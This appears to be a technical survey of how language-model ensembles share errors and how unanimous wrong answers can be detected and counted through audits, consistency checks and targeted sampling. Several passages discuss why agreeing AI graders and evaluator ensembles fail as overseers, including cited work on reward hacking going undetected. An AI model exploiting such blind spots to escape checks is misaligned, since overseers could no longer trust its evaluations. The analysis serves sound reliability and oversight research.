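The mixed panels gave more right answers on AIME-2024 than the repeated samples did, but their agreement predicted correctness less well, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. One possible reason is that a weak member of a mixed panel often disagrees on questions that the others answer correctly, which makes a split vote weaker evidence of a wrong answer.

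A training experiment also suggests that a model's most common answer repeats the model's errors. Liu trained a small language model on its own solutions, keeping only those that matched a target answer, then tested it on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points when the target was the model's own most common answer, by 4.5 when it was the consensus of three other models, and by 5.5 when it was the correct answer. For a larger model, using its own most common answer worked about as well as using the other models' consensus. Each result comes from a single training run.

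### The jury model

Liu describes a panel with three numbers, all measured on labeled questions:

- a, the average accuracy of the members
- ρ, the average correlation between two members' errors
- s, the probability that a member that is wrong gives the one wrong answer that other members also tend to give

The error rate θ(x) varies between questions according to a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − a)k and ak, where k = 1/ρ − 1. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the members err independently once the question is fixed. A wrong member gives the shared wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise an answer that nobody else gives. The shared-error floor for N members is then

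floor = s^N · E[θ^N], where E[θ^N] is the product of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j) for j from 0 to N − 1.

The first factor is the chance that all N members give the same wrong answer, given that they are all wrong, and the second is the chance that they are all wrong.

For four members that are each right on 80 percent of questions, with ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, k is 1. All four are wrong on 7.0 percent of questions, and the floor is 0.6⁴ × 7.0 percent, or 0.9 percent. The model also gives the accuracy at each agreement count, here with ties broken at random.

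| Agreement count | Share of questions | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.8% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 77.3% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 16.6% |

If s were 1, the floor would be 7.0 percent, and unanimous answers would be right only 90.1 percent of the time. The members' accuracy and the correlation between their errors would not change, so an engineer cannot determine from those two numbers alone how far to trust a unanimous panel.

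The model is weak for larger panels because it uses the same s for every question. This makes the floor shrink quickly as members join, and with ten members it would be about 0.02 percent in this example. But on a question where every member shares a misconception, s is effectively 1, so adding members would not remove the error. Averaging such questions with ordinary ones hides this problem. The formula is therefore safer for describing a panel of a given size than for predicting what a much larger one would do.

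### Seven benchmarks

Liu compared these predictions with the four models' actual votes. For this test, Liu replaced s with separate shares for up to six common wrong answers, because a single shared answer fitted badly when there were many options.

| Benchmark (number of questions) | Vote is right: predicted / measured | Unanimous votes | Right when unanimous | Unanimous errors: predicted / measured |
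|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics (1,319) | 97.5% / 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.0% / 1.4% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics (500) | 95.9% / 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.6% / 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad mathematics (674) | 75.9% / 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 2.2% / 4.0% |
| AIME-2024 (30) | 75.6% / 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 1.1% / 0% |
| AIME-2025 (30) | 53.1% / 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 1.6% / 0% |
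| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 38.1% / 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% / 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge (1,000) | 46.1% / 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 15.5% / 14.3% |

Unanimous answers were more accurate than answers overall on every benchmark. The improvement was largest on the benchmarks where the models did worst. On GPQA, the vote was right on 37 percent of all questions but 77 percent of those with unanimous answers.

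The predicted accuracy of the vote was too high on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 2.8 points. Liu's formula counts every tie that includes the right answer as a win, which may explain part of the error. In the four-member example, that rule would raise the predicted accuracy from 85.0 to 88.4 percent. The inputs came from the same questions as the votes, so this is more a test of the model's form than a forecast. When Liu instead took the shares of wrong answers from the other six benchmarks, the average error was about the same.

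The perfect scores on AIME are based on only 16 unanimous answers in total, so the true error rate could be as high as 17 percent.

The high error rates on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are also uncertain. Liu's panel scored 45.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, but in another study Chen found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the panel's members, scored 85.0 percent alone on a sample of the benchmark. A gap that large suggests a difference in prompts or grading. If Liu's grading marked right answers as wrong, some of the unanimous errors were not errors.

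Liu read all six unanimous errors on GPQA and found that in two, the four models had given the right answer in a different form. In a third, all four reported an energy per mole, while the reference answer gave the same quantity per gram. Others look more like real shared mistakes. On a question about a particle accelerator, for example, all four models made the same assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

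### When the vote loses to its best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Two models picking at random from the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The models' most common answer was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

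Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. That is true compared with the best model, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model answered only 74.6 percent of the questions correctly. The vote combined the four models that did better than it with eleven weaker ones, which often chose the same wrong option.

At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the group "knows" the answers but that voting cannot extract them. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time. Lucky guesses largely disappear when models have to write their own answers, as in Chen's test with science questions.

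All 15 models got five of the legal questions wrong. In two of these, the right option was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a more concrete option. Another depended on a document that the prompt did not include. Manrique and colleagues classed the last two as ambiguous or a matter of contested doctrine.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member when the members differ in accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from a panel of 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. On the easier mix, Chen also tried four automatic methods of predicting which model would answer each question correctly, but none beat the best single model by more than about half a point. One of these methods, a language model that read a description of each candidate,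 chose the same model every time.

Voting among different models did better when the models were similar in accuracy. Chen took six models that were right on 74 to 86.5 percent of questions and compared votes of three different models with votes of three answers from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models and 0.80 between repeated answers. The votes of different models were 2.7 points more accurate on average. On competition mathematics, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

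### Panels that read the same evidence

A vote among models can also be more accurate than the best single model, even when the models' accuracy varies widely. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 37 to 88 percent. The most common answer was right on 153 questions, and the best single model was right on 148.

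They then repeated the test, giving every model the same written report on each question. An automated system had compiled the reports from a radiology reference site.

| | Question only | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Median share giving the most common answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions the best single model got right | 148 | 154 |
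| Questions the vote got right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions where at least 80 percent agreed on a wrong answer | 1 | 3 |

The report made most models more accurate and brought their answers closer together, but the majority vote became slightly less accurate. Differences of four or five questions could easily be due to chance, but they are consistent with the report mostly helping models that the others would have outvoted anyway when it pointed to the right answer, and moving many models to the same wrong answer when it was misleading. On 11 questions, agreement increased and the majority was wrong.

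Agreement remained informative in both tests. When the models saw only the question, the median share giving the most common answer was 88 percent when that answer was right and 56 percent when it was wrong. At least half of the questions had 85 percent agreement or more, and only one of those answers was wrong, so the risk of error at that level of agreement was at most about 1 percent. When the models also saw the shared report, the same calculation gives a maximum risk of about 3.5 percent.

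### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers replace survey participants with language models, asking each model to answer as a random person from a given country. They can compare several models' estimates before collecting any human answers. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether disagreement among six models reveals which estimates are wrong, using 60 opinion questions that people in 12 countries had already answered.

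Each model's estimate is the sum of three parts:

estimate = true value + error shared by all the models + the model's own deviation.

Disagreement among models depends only on the errors they don't share. If six models all overstate support for a policy by 15 points, they agree as closely as they would if they were all correct. But if they overstate it by 15 points in both Kenya and Japan, the estimated difference between the two countries is still correct, because the shared error cancels.

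Zerhoudi found that all six models shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors, and that about two thirds of that shared variance was the same in every country. Disagreement therefore predicted errors in estimated differences between countries better than errors in estimated levels within one country. When estimates off by more than 10 percentage points were counted as wrong, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.87 for differences and 0.71 for levels.

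To check this explanation, Zerhoudi estimated the shared error on each question from human answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five countries. The average error in the levels fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. The disagreement among the models did not change, because the correction shifted all six models' estimates by the same amount.

The ranking was useful, but the estimates were still untrustworthy. Of the differences that could be clearly judged right or wrong, 63.7 percent were wrong. Referring the fifth with the most disagreement to human participants reduced this to 54.8 percent among the rest. Nearly half of all differences were too imprecise to judge.

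For five of the six models, the spread of a single model's repeated answers predicted its own errors with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58, while disagreement between models reached 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates. Liu found the opposite on AIME-2024. The tasks are very different, since a model's answers in a survey may vary because it is imitating varied people, not because it is uncertain. It would therefore be unwise to assume that either kind of agreement ranks answers better in general.

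### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

Two studies from 2025 found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

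| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2.2 points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their shared errors, even when their makers and designs differed. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5.5 points in this agreement. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, though Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

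Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Their measure has the same form as error consistency, (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀), but c is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to its own probabilities. The baseline c₀ is the agreement expected if the models err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

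These similarities also matter when one model grades another, which amounts to a panel of two. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks as correct wrong answers that match its own. In Goel and colleagues' tests, judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) challenges the baseline used in both studies. Both compare models with independent ones of the same ability, but treat all questions as equally hard. When the 2026 analysis also accounted for each question's difficulty, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some of the earlier findings were reversed.

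A hypothetical example shows how the questions alone could produce such a trend. Suppose each question has three wrong options. On ordinary questions, models that err choose among them at random, so two wrong answers match a third of the time. On trick questions, all models that err choose the same option. If weak models miss both kinds equally often, their shared errors match two thirds of the time. If strong models miss only the trick questions, their shared errors always match. The strong models look more alike because they miss only the questions on which wrong answers coincide.

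Goel and colleagues had considered difficulty and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they did not think difficulty explained their trend. The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers estimate a question's difficulty from the same models whose similarity they want to measure. If all the models share a misconception, the question looks difficult, and researchers may attribute the shared error to the question's difficulty. The cause matters little to someone relying on a vote, because a shared wrong answer goes unnoticed either way.

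More similar errors do not necessarily make agreement less reliable, since better models also make fewer errors. Compare two invented pairs of models.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Both are wrong | 15% | 6% |
| They give the same wrong answer when both are wrong | 50% | 70% |
| Risk when they agree | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Share of one model's errors that the other repeats exactly | 25% | 42% |

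Agreement is more trustworthy in the stronger pair, although the second model exposes a smaller share of the first one's errors.

### Choosing models that fail differently

The trend with accuracy is an average, and some pairs of models share fewer errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to find such pairs without any labels by compressing the models' writing. If C is the size of a text after compression, the distance between texts x and y is

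[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)),

where xy is the two texts joined together. If x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the joined text to 700, the distance is 300/500, or 0.6. Texts with more patterns in common compress better together and have a smaller distance. Tieman and Markou also measured the distance after shuffling the bytes in each text, and used this to remove the effects of length and of how often each character occurs.

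One study used compression to measure how differently 38 models wrote when answering 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the results with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. For each pair of models, the researchers used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would coincide, so the baseline accounts for wrong options that attract many models. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed.

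Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models. These groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other groups of similar accuracy.

### Ranking answers when the vote loses

Agreement within an ensemble can help rank answers by reliability even if the ensemble's vote is less accurate than its best member. Weak members make the vote less accurate when they outvote a stronger one on difficult questions. But they still get many easy questions right, so full agreement tends to occur on questions that are easy for all members.

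The Colombian law results allow a rough check of how reliable unanimous answers are. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Even if they had chosen the same wrong option on all five, their unanimous answers would have been right 95 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model on the whole test.

A lawyer could therefore keep Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and use the other 14 models only to decide which answers to check. Gemini was wrong on 29 questions, and on at least 24 of those another model was right. Checking Gemini's answer to every question on which the models disagreed would catch those errors, but the lawyer would have to check between 205 and 210 of the 305 answers.

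Liu found a similar pattern in a test of four models on 164 short programming tasks, counting programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs. The models' consensus was right on 90.9 percent of the tasks, below the best model's 93.3 percent. The consensus was right on 95.2 percent of the tasks where all four programs agreed, but on only 52.9 percent of the rest.

Agreement can also help when nobody knows in advance which model is best, and it does not always require running every model. Liu asked two of the four models first and brought in the other two only if the first pair disagreed. On MATH-500, the first pair disagreed on 11 percent of the problems, and the method matched the accuracy of all four models while using an average of 2.2 answers per problem. On GPQA, the first pair disagreed on 70 percent of the questions, which raised the average to 3.4 answers.

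## How can unanimous errors be found and counted?

Without an answer key, an ensemble's votes can prove that it has made errors only on inputs where its members disagree. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, works out what classifiers' answers alone reveal about their accuracy. If two classifiers disagree about an input, at least one is wrong, but if they agree on every input, they could both be right every time, wrong every time, or anything in between.

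Suppose two classifiers give identical answers to ten yes-or-no questions, "yes" to four and "no" to six. Anywhere from none to all of the four "yes" answers could be right, and the same is true of the six "no" answers. That leaves 5 × 7 = 35 possible results, with total scores from zero to ten. Eight more classifiers with identical answers would leave the same 35 possibilities.

With two classes, the average error rate of two classifiers is D/2 + S, where D is the share of inputs they disagree on and S is the share on which both are wrong. The votes determine D, but S could be anywhere from zero to 1 − D. Two classifiers that disagree on 10 percent of inputs could therefore have an average error rate anywhere from 5 to 95 percent.

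Adding members to an ensemble increases the number of voting patterns that reveal an error. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) points out that only two of the 2^N possible patterns are unanimous. With ten members, the other 1,022 patterns all show that at least one member is wrong, but most inputs may still produce a unanimous vote, which doesn't reveal whether the members are right.

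Corrada-Emmanuel uses disagreement to build an alarm. An engineer sets a minimum accuracy for every class, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let all the classifiers reach that minimum. In one example, a panel of people and GPT-4 each graded 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. The panel preferred the first answer 5 times, preferred the second 10 times and called 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first 4 times, preferred the second 18 times and called 3 ties.

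Suppose each grader must be right on at least 70 percent of the comparisons where the first answer is better, and likewise for those where the second is better and for ties. GPT-4 preferred the first answer only four times, so the answer key could contain at most five comparisons where the first is better. By the same reasoning, it could contain at most 14 where the second is better and four ties. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must miss the 70 percent requirement. The alarm doesn't identify which one, and it assumes that every comparison has a correct grade. If GPT-4 had given the same grades as the panel, the alarm would not have gone off at any required accuracy.

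The same limit applies to evaluators that give scores. Like the simulated survey respondents, they can agree closely while making the same error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that scores and disagreements cannot reveal such an error without an outside measure of quality or some further assumption about the errors.

### Auditing unanimous answers

The most direct outside measure is an audit, in which people find the correct answers for a random sample of the unanimous inputs. If the risk of error among unanimous answers is r, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. A sample with no errors therefore gives the 95 percent confidence limit of 3/n mentioned earlier, and each error found raises the limit.

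| Errors found | Upper limit on the risk | Checks for a limit of 1% | Checks for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 470 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 | about 63,000 |

At five minutes per check, 30,000 checks would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Adding members to the ensemble does not reduce the number of checks. The auditors should choose the sample size in advance, since sampling until the result looks good weakens the guarantee.

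In the earlier example of a ten-member ensemble, 50 of 6,569 unanimous answers were wrong, a risk of 0.76 percent. An audit of 300 unanimous answers would have about a 10 percent chance of finding no errors. The auditors could then correctly conclude that the risk was probably below 1 percent, but not that there were no unanimous errors. Multiplying this 1 percent limit by the share of inputs that received unanimous answers gives a limit of about 0.66 percent of all inputs.

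The calculation assumes that the auditors recognize every error they check. If they miss half of them, the limit after a clean audit doubles to 6/n. Unanimous errors are a particular concern because a feature that misleads every member, such as extremely faint bleeding on a brain scan, may mislead the auditor too. Hiding the ensemble's answer until the auditor has decided would probably help.

Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the reference an auditor uses to measure quality looks exactly like an error common to all the evaluators. Using two references removes this effect if the references' errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. An exact checking program and a separate judge would therefore be a more credible pair of references than two closely related language models.

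### Reviewing only the disputed cases

Reviewing disputed cases corrects many errors per hour of work, but it doesn't reveal errors in the unanimous cases. In the brain-bleed study, the disputed scans contained 454 of the detector's errors. Counting only those errors would give an error rate of 15.6 percent across all 2,919 scans, but the true rate was 20.3 percent. A radiologist could not estimate the difference without checking some of the unanimous scans.

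In discrepancy analysis, medical researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test to settle only the cases where the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, notes that experts typically advise against the method because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites it as an example of verification bias, which can arise when researchers know the truth only for an unrepresentative group of patients.

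Suppose 100 patients have a disease, a new test and a second test each miss ten of them, and six patients are missed by both. If researchers determine the true diagnosis only where the tests disagree, they never learn about the six, so they calculate that the new test detects 90 of 94 patients, or 96 percent, instead of 90 of 100. If both tests missed the same ten patients, the new test would appear perfect. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* finds a similar effect in cancer screening trials, where the size of the bias depends partly on the chance that two tests miss the same case.

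### Sampling where failures cluster

When errors are rare, random checks are inefficient because nearly all of them confirm right answers. If errors cluster on recognizable kinds of input, engineers can sample those inputs more often and correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall error rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to measure very low error rates in language models. Five nines means 99.999 percent accuracy, or one error in 100,000.

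Researchers turned each of nine school mathematics problems into a template whose names and numbers could vary, with about 100,000 versions per template. A program can calculate the right answer to every version, so checking takes almost no effort. Three fairly small models answered each version many times, and a version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied. These failures include split votes, but the same method could count only unanimous errors.

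For each model, they found a template on which a single setting accounted for most of the failures:

| Model | Setting | Share of failures on that template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One cup of water in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An area of 35 | 81% |

In the first case, Qwen repeatedly converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, although the problem did not call for it. The other two models made multiplication mistakes. Failures became more concentrated as the number of votes rose and occasional errors were outvoted.

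Kim, Gu and colleagues find the troublesome settings with a procedure called the cross-entropy method. It begins by sampling every setting equally often. After each round, it raises the probability of the settings that appeared in failures and lowers the others, then samples again. After ten rounds, it mixes the result with some ordinary random sampling. If P(z) is the normal probability of version z and Q(z) is its probability under the new sampling, the estimated failure rate from n samples is

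(1/n) · Σ f(z) · P(z)/Q(z),

where f(z) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio P(z)/Q(z) gives less weight to failures on versions that were sampled more often than normal.

For example, suppose one setting appears in 1 percent of versions, and versions with it fail 10 percent of the time while all others succeed. The true failure rate is 0.1 percent. Among 10,000 ordinary samples, about ten would fail, so the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of about 32 percent of its value. If half of the samples had the setting instead, about 500 would fail. Each failure would have a weight of 0.02, so the estimate would still be 0.1 percent, but its standard error would fall to about 4 percent of its value.

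The reduction in samples varied widely. On one template with 16 votes per version, an equally precise estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite took 156 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling. With four votes on the same template, it took almost as many samples as ordinary sampling. Most reductions exceeded a factor of two, but there was practically none on a template where Gemini failed 2.6 percent of the time and its failures were more spread out. These figures refer to the number of versions sampled, and each version still needs all its votes.

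The method also revealed differences between models that all looked nearly perfect. On one template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025 percent of versions, Gemini on 0.033 percent and Qwen on 0.061 percent. When a model had no failures in a million samples, the 99 percent upper limit on its failure rate was 0.00053 percent, or about one in 190,000.

### When sampling misses a failure region

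The weighted estimate is correct on average only if every version that can fail has some chance of selection. Mixing in ordinary sampling guarantees this, but a real sample may still miss an unsuspected kind of failure, and concentrating on known failures can make that more likely. Suppose one version in 100,000 always fails for a reason unrelated to the known cluster. If 10,000 of 100,000 samples are ordinary and the rest avoid this kind of version, the chance of missing it is about 90 percent. If all 100,000 samples were ordinary, the chance would be 37 percent.

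The reported margin of error may give no warning that an estimate is far too low. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a quantity that follows a bell curve, where a system fails at both extremes but engineers sample around only one of them. Suppose the quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails above 3 or below −2. The true failure rate is 2.4 percent. If engineers draw 10,000 samples from a bell curve centered on 3 with the same standard deviation, almost certainly none will fall below −2. The estimate will then be about 0.13 percent, 18 times too low, but the samples will be consistent enough to make it look precise.

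As a safer alternative, Arief and colleagues train a classifier to find a region that contains every failure, then estimate that region's probability. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate instead of a direct estimate. The limit is guaranteed only if, roughly, making a dangerous case more extreme never makes it safe. School mathematics problems do not obviously have that property, since an area of 35 can cause failures when an area of 36 does not.

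Such methods also cover only the inputs their designers can generate. Testing a model on a template with variable numbers will not show that it misreads some other kind of question. Photographs and medical scans are harder to cover, because no simple program can produce every relevant variation with its correct label.

### Asking the same question another way

Engineers can also look for unanimous errors by changing an input in a way that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, the ensemble got at least one version wrong, even if all its classifiers agreed on each version.

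Repeating the same question often does not expose unanimous errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines cases in which a language model gives the same wrong answer every time, and finds that these errors persist or become more frequent in larger models. It tests four detection methods, including semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an AUROC of 0.88 for semantic entropy on errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on errors that did not.

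Althoubi also found that a model repeats its errors more when it writes out its reasoning first. The experiment tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on five benchmarks, and in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on than off. On graduate-level science questions, for example, the smaller model's match rate rose from 65 to 77 percent. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, but repeating the question was less likely to reveal those that remained.

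Charts are well suited to testing whether varying the input works better than repeating it, because a program can redraw the same data in another style without changing the answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, gave three models questions about 1,050 sets of data, each drawn in eight styles. Agreement across the eight drawings predicted correctness better than agreement across eight answers to one drawing, with an AUROC 0.10 higher on average. The majority answer across the drawings was also 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points more accurate.

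Changing the software library that drew the chart accounted for most of the measurable effect. Adding or removing bar labels had less than half as much effect, and most other changes, such as marker shape or font, had no clear effect. An engineer who tried many superficial variations could therefore get eight matching answers and learn very little.

Khanbayov and Kurban also work out when agreement guarantees a right answer. If the most common wrong answer never makes up more than 1/L of all the wrong answers to a question, it can't get more than 1/L of the votes, even if the model is never right. Any answer with a larger share must therefore be correct. When L is 2, any answer with more than half the votes is correct, but when L is 1, all the wrong votes can go to one answer, so even a unanimous answer can be wrong.

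On charts where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. For a typical chart of that kind, the threshold would be 67 to 75 percent agreement. But about half of those charts had a lower L, so answers above the threshold could still be wrong. Measuring L also requires knowing the correct answers, and L may differ for other kinds of question. The theorem applies to agreement across all possible drawings, which a sample of eight tends to overstate.

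Results with reworded text are more mixed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that language models often answer a question correctly in one wording but not another. When the models wrote their own paraphrases before answering, six of seven did better. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports that rewording a question was not consistently better than repeating it as a measure of confidence. Another simple test is to reorder multiple-choice options. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which this cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50 to 29 percent, which suggests that some of the original agreement depended on an option's position.

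A model with a misconception can give the same wrong answer however a question is worded. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), models gave mostly the same wrong answer across paraphrases on 60 to 75 percent of questions about cause and effect. The paper interprets this as a sign that the questions are ambiguous, but such a misconception would produce the same pattern. Paraphrasing a question also doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, as redrawing a chart does. A paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, so a correct change of answer can look like an error.

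Training a model to give consistent answers can make these tests less useful. In five separate runs, Khanbayov and Kurban trained one model on its own majority answers across the eight drawings. On chart types left out of training, agreement among its answers rose in every run, while the accuracy of its majority answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points.

### Claims that cannot both be true

Another test uses two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both has made an error, which we can detect without knowing which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, because the models accept the same false claim at least that often.

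The floor misses cases in which both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent with each other and look just like correct ones. Suppose that, out of 100 such pairs of claims, there are six in which both models accept both claims and another 84 in which they accept exactly one claim in common. The models then share an error on between six and 90 pairs. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no method can narrow this range without labels or further assumptions.

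They tested 15 open-weight models on facts, reading comprehension, logical inference and film reviews. They used both the models' stated answers and linear probes, simple classifiers trained to judge a claim from a model's internal activity. After correcting for a tendency to answer "yes", they found that the floor accounted for 30 to 78 percent of the errors shared by two models' stated answers, depending on the data set. For one type of probe on reading comprehension, it accounted for only 5 percent. These probes were trained on both claims in each pair, so they rarely contradicted themselves, and in 73 percent of their shared errors both probes accepted only the false claim.

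Other methods estimate error rates from patterns of agreement by assuming that, for any given true answer, members err independently. The Dawid–Skene estimator, a standard example, can therefore treat a shared error as evidence that the answer is right. On film reviews, 51 of 78 pairs of models shared errors more often than the maximum rate implied by the estimator.

The consistency floor avoids the independence assumption, but it requires pairs of claims in which exactly one is true. If both are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error. Many classification tasks also have no natural opposite claim to test.

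### Finding errors and counting them

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that two probes both accept by how likely they are to be false. Its input is the models' internal activity, which can contain information that the votes leave out. On the kind of data it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.82 with one type of probe and 0.73 with the other. On unfamiliar data, its AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, and for some pairs of models the detector did worse than chance. Using both models' activity was no better than using one model's alone.

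A simpler score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It measures how close the less certain of the two probes was to rejecting the claim. With the second type of probe, its AUROC was 0.77, higher than the trained detector's. This suggests that in many shared errors, at least one model is unsure. The score offers little help with errors that both models make confidently.

A detector can help auditors find unanimous errors without much improving their estimate of how many there are. Suppose a detector ranks the 6,569 unanimous answers from the earlier example by how likely they are to be wrong, and 30 of the 50 errors are in the top tenth. If auditors check 300 answers from the top tenth and 300 from the rest, they will find about 15 errors, compared with about five from 600 random checks. But the standard error of their estimate of the total falls only from about 22 to 20.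 Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 5,912 answers outside the top tenth, where 300 checks would find about one of the 20 errors.
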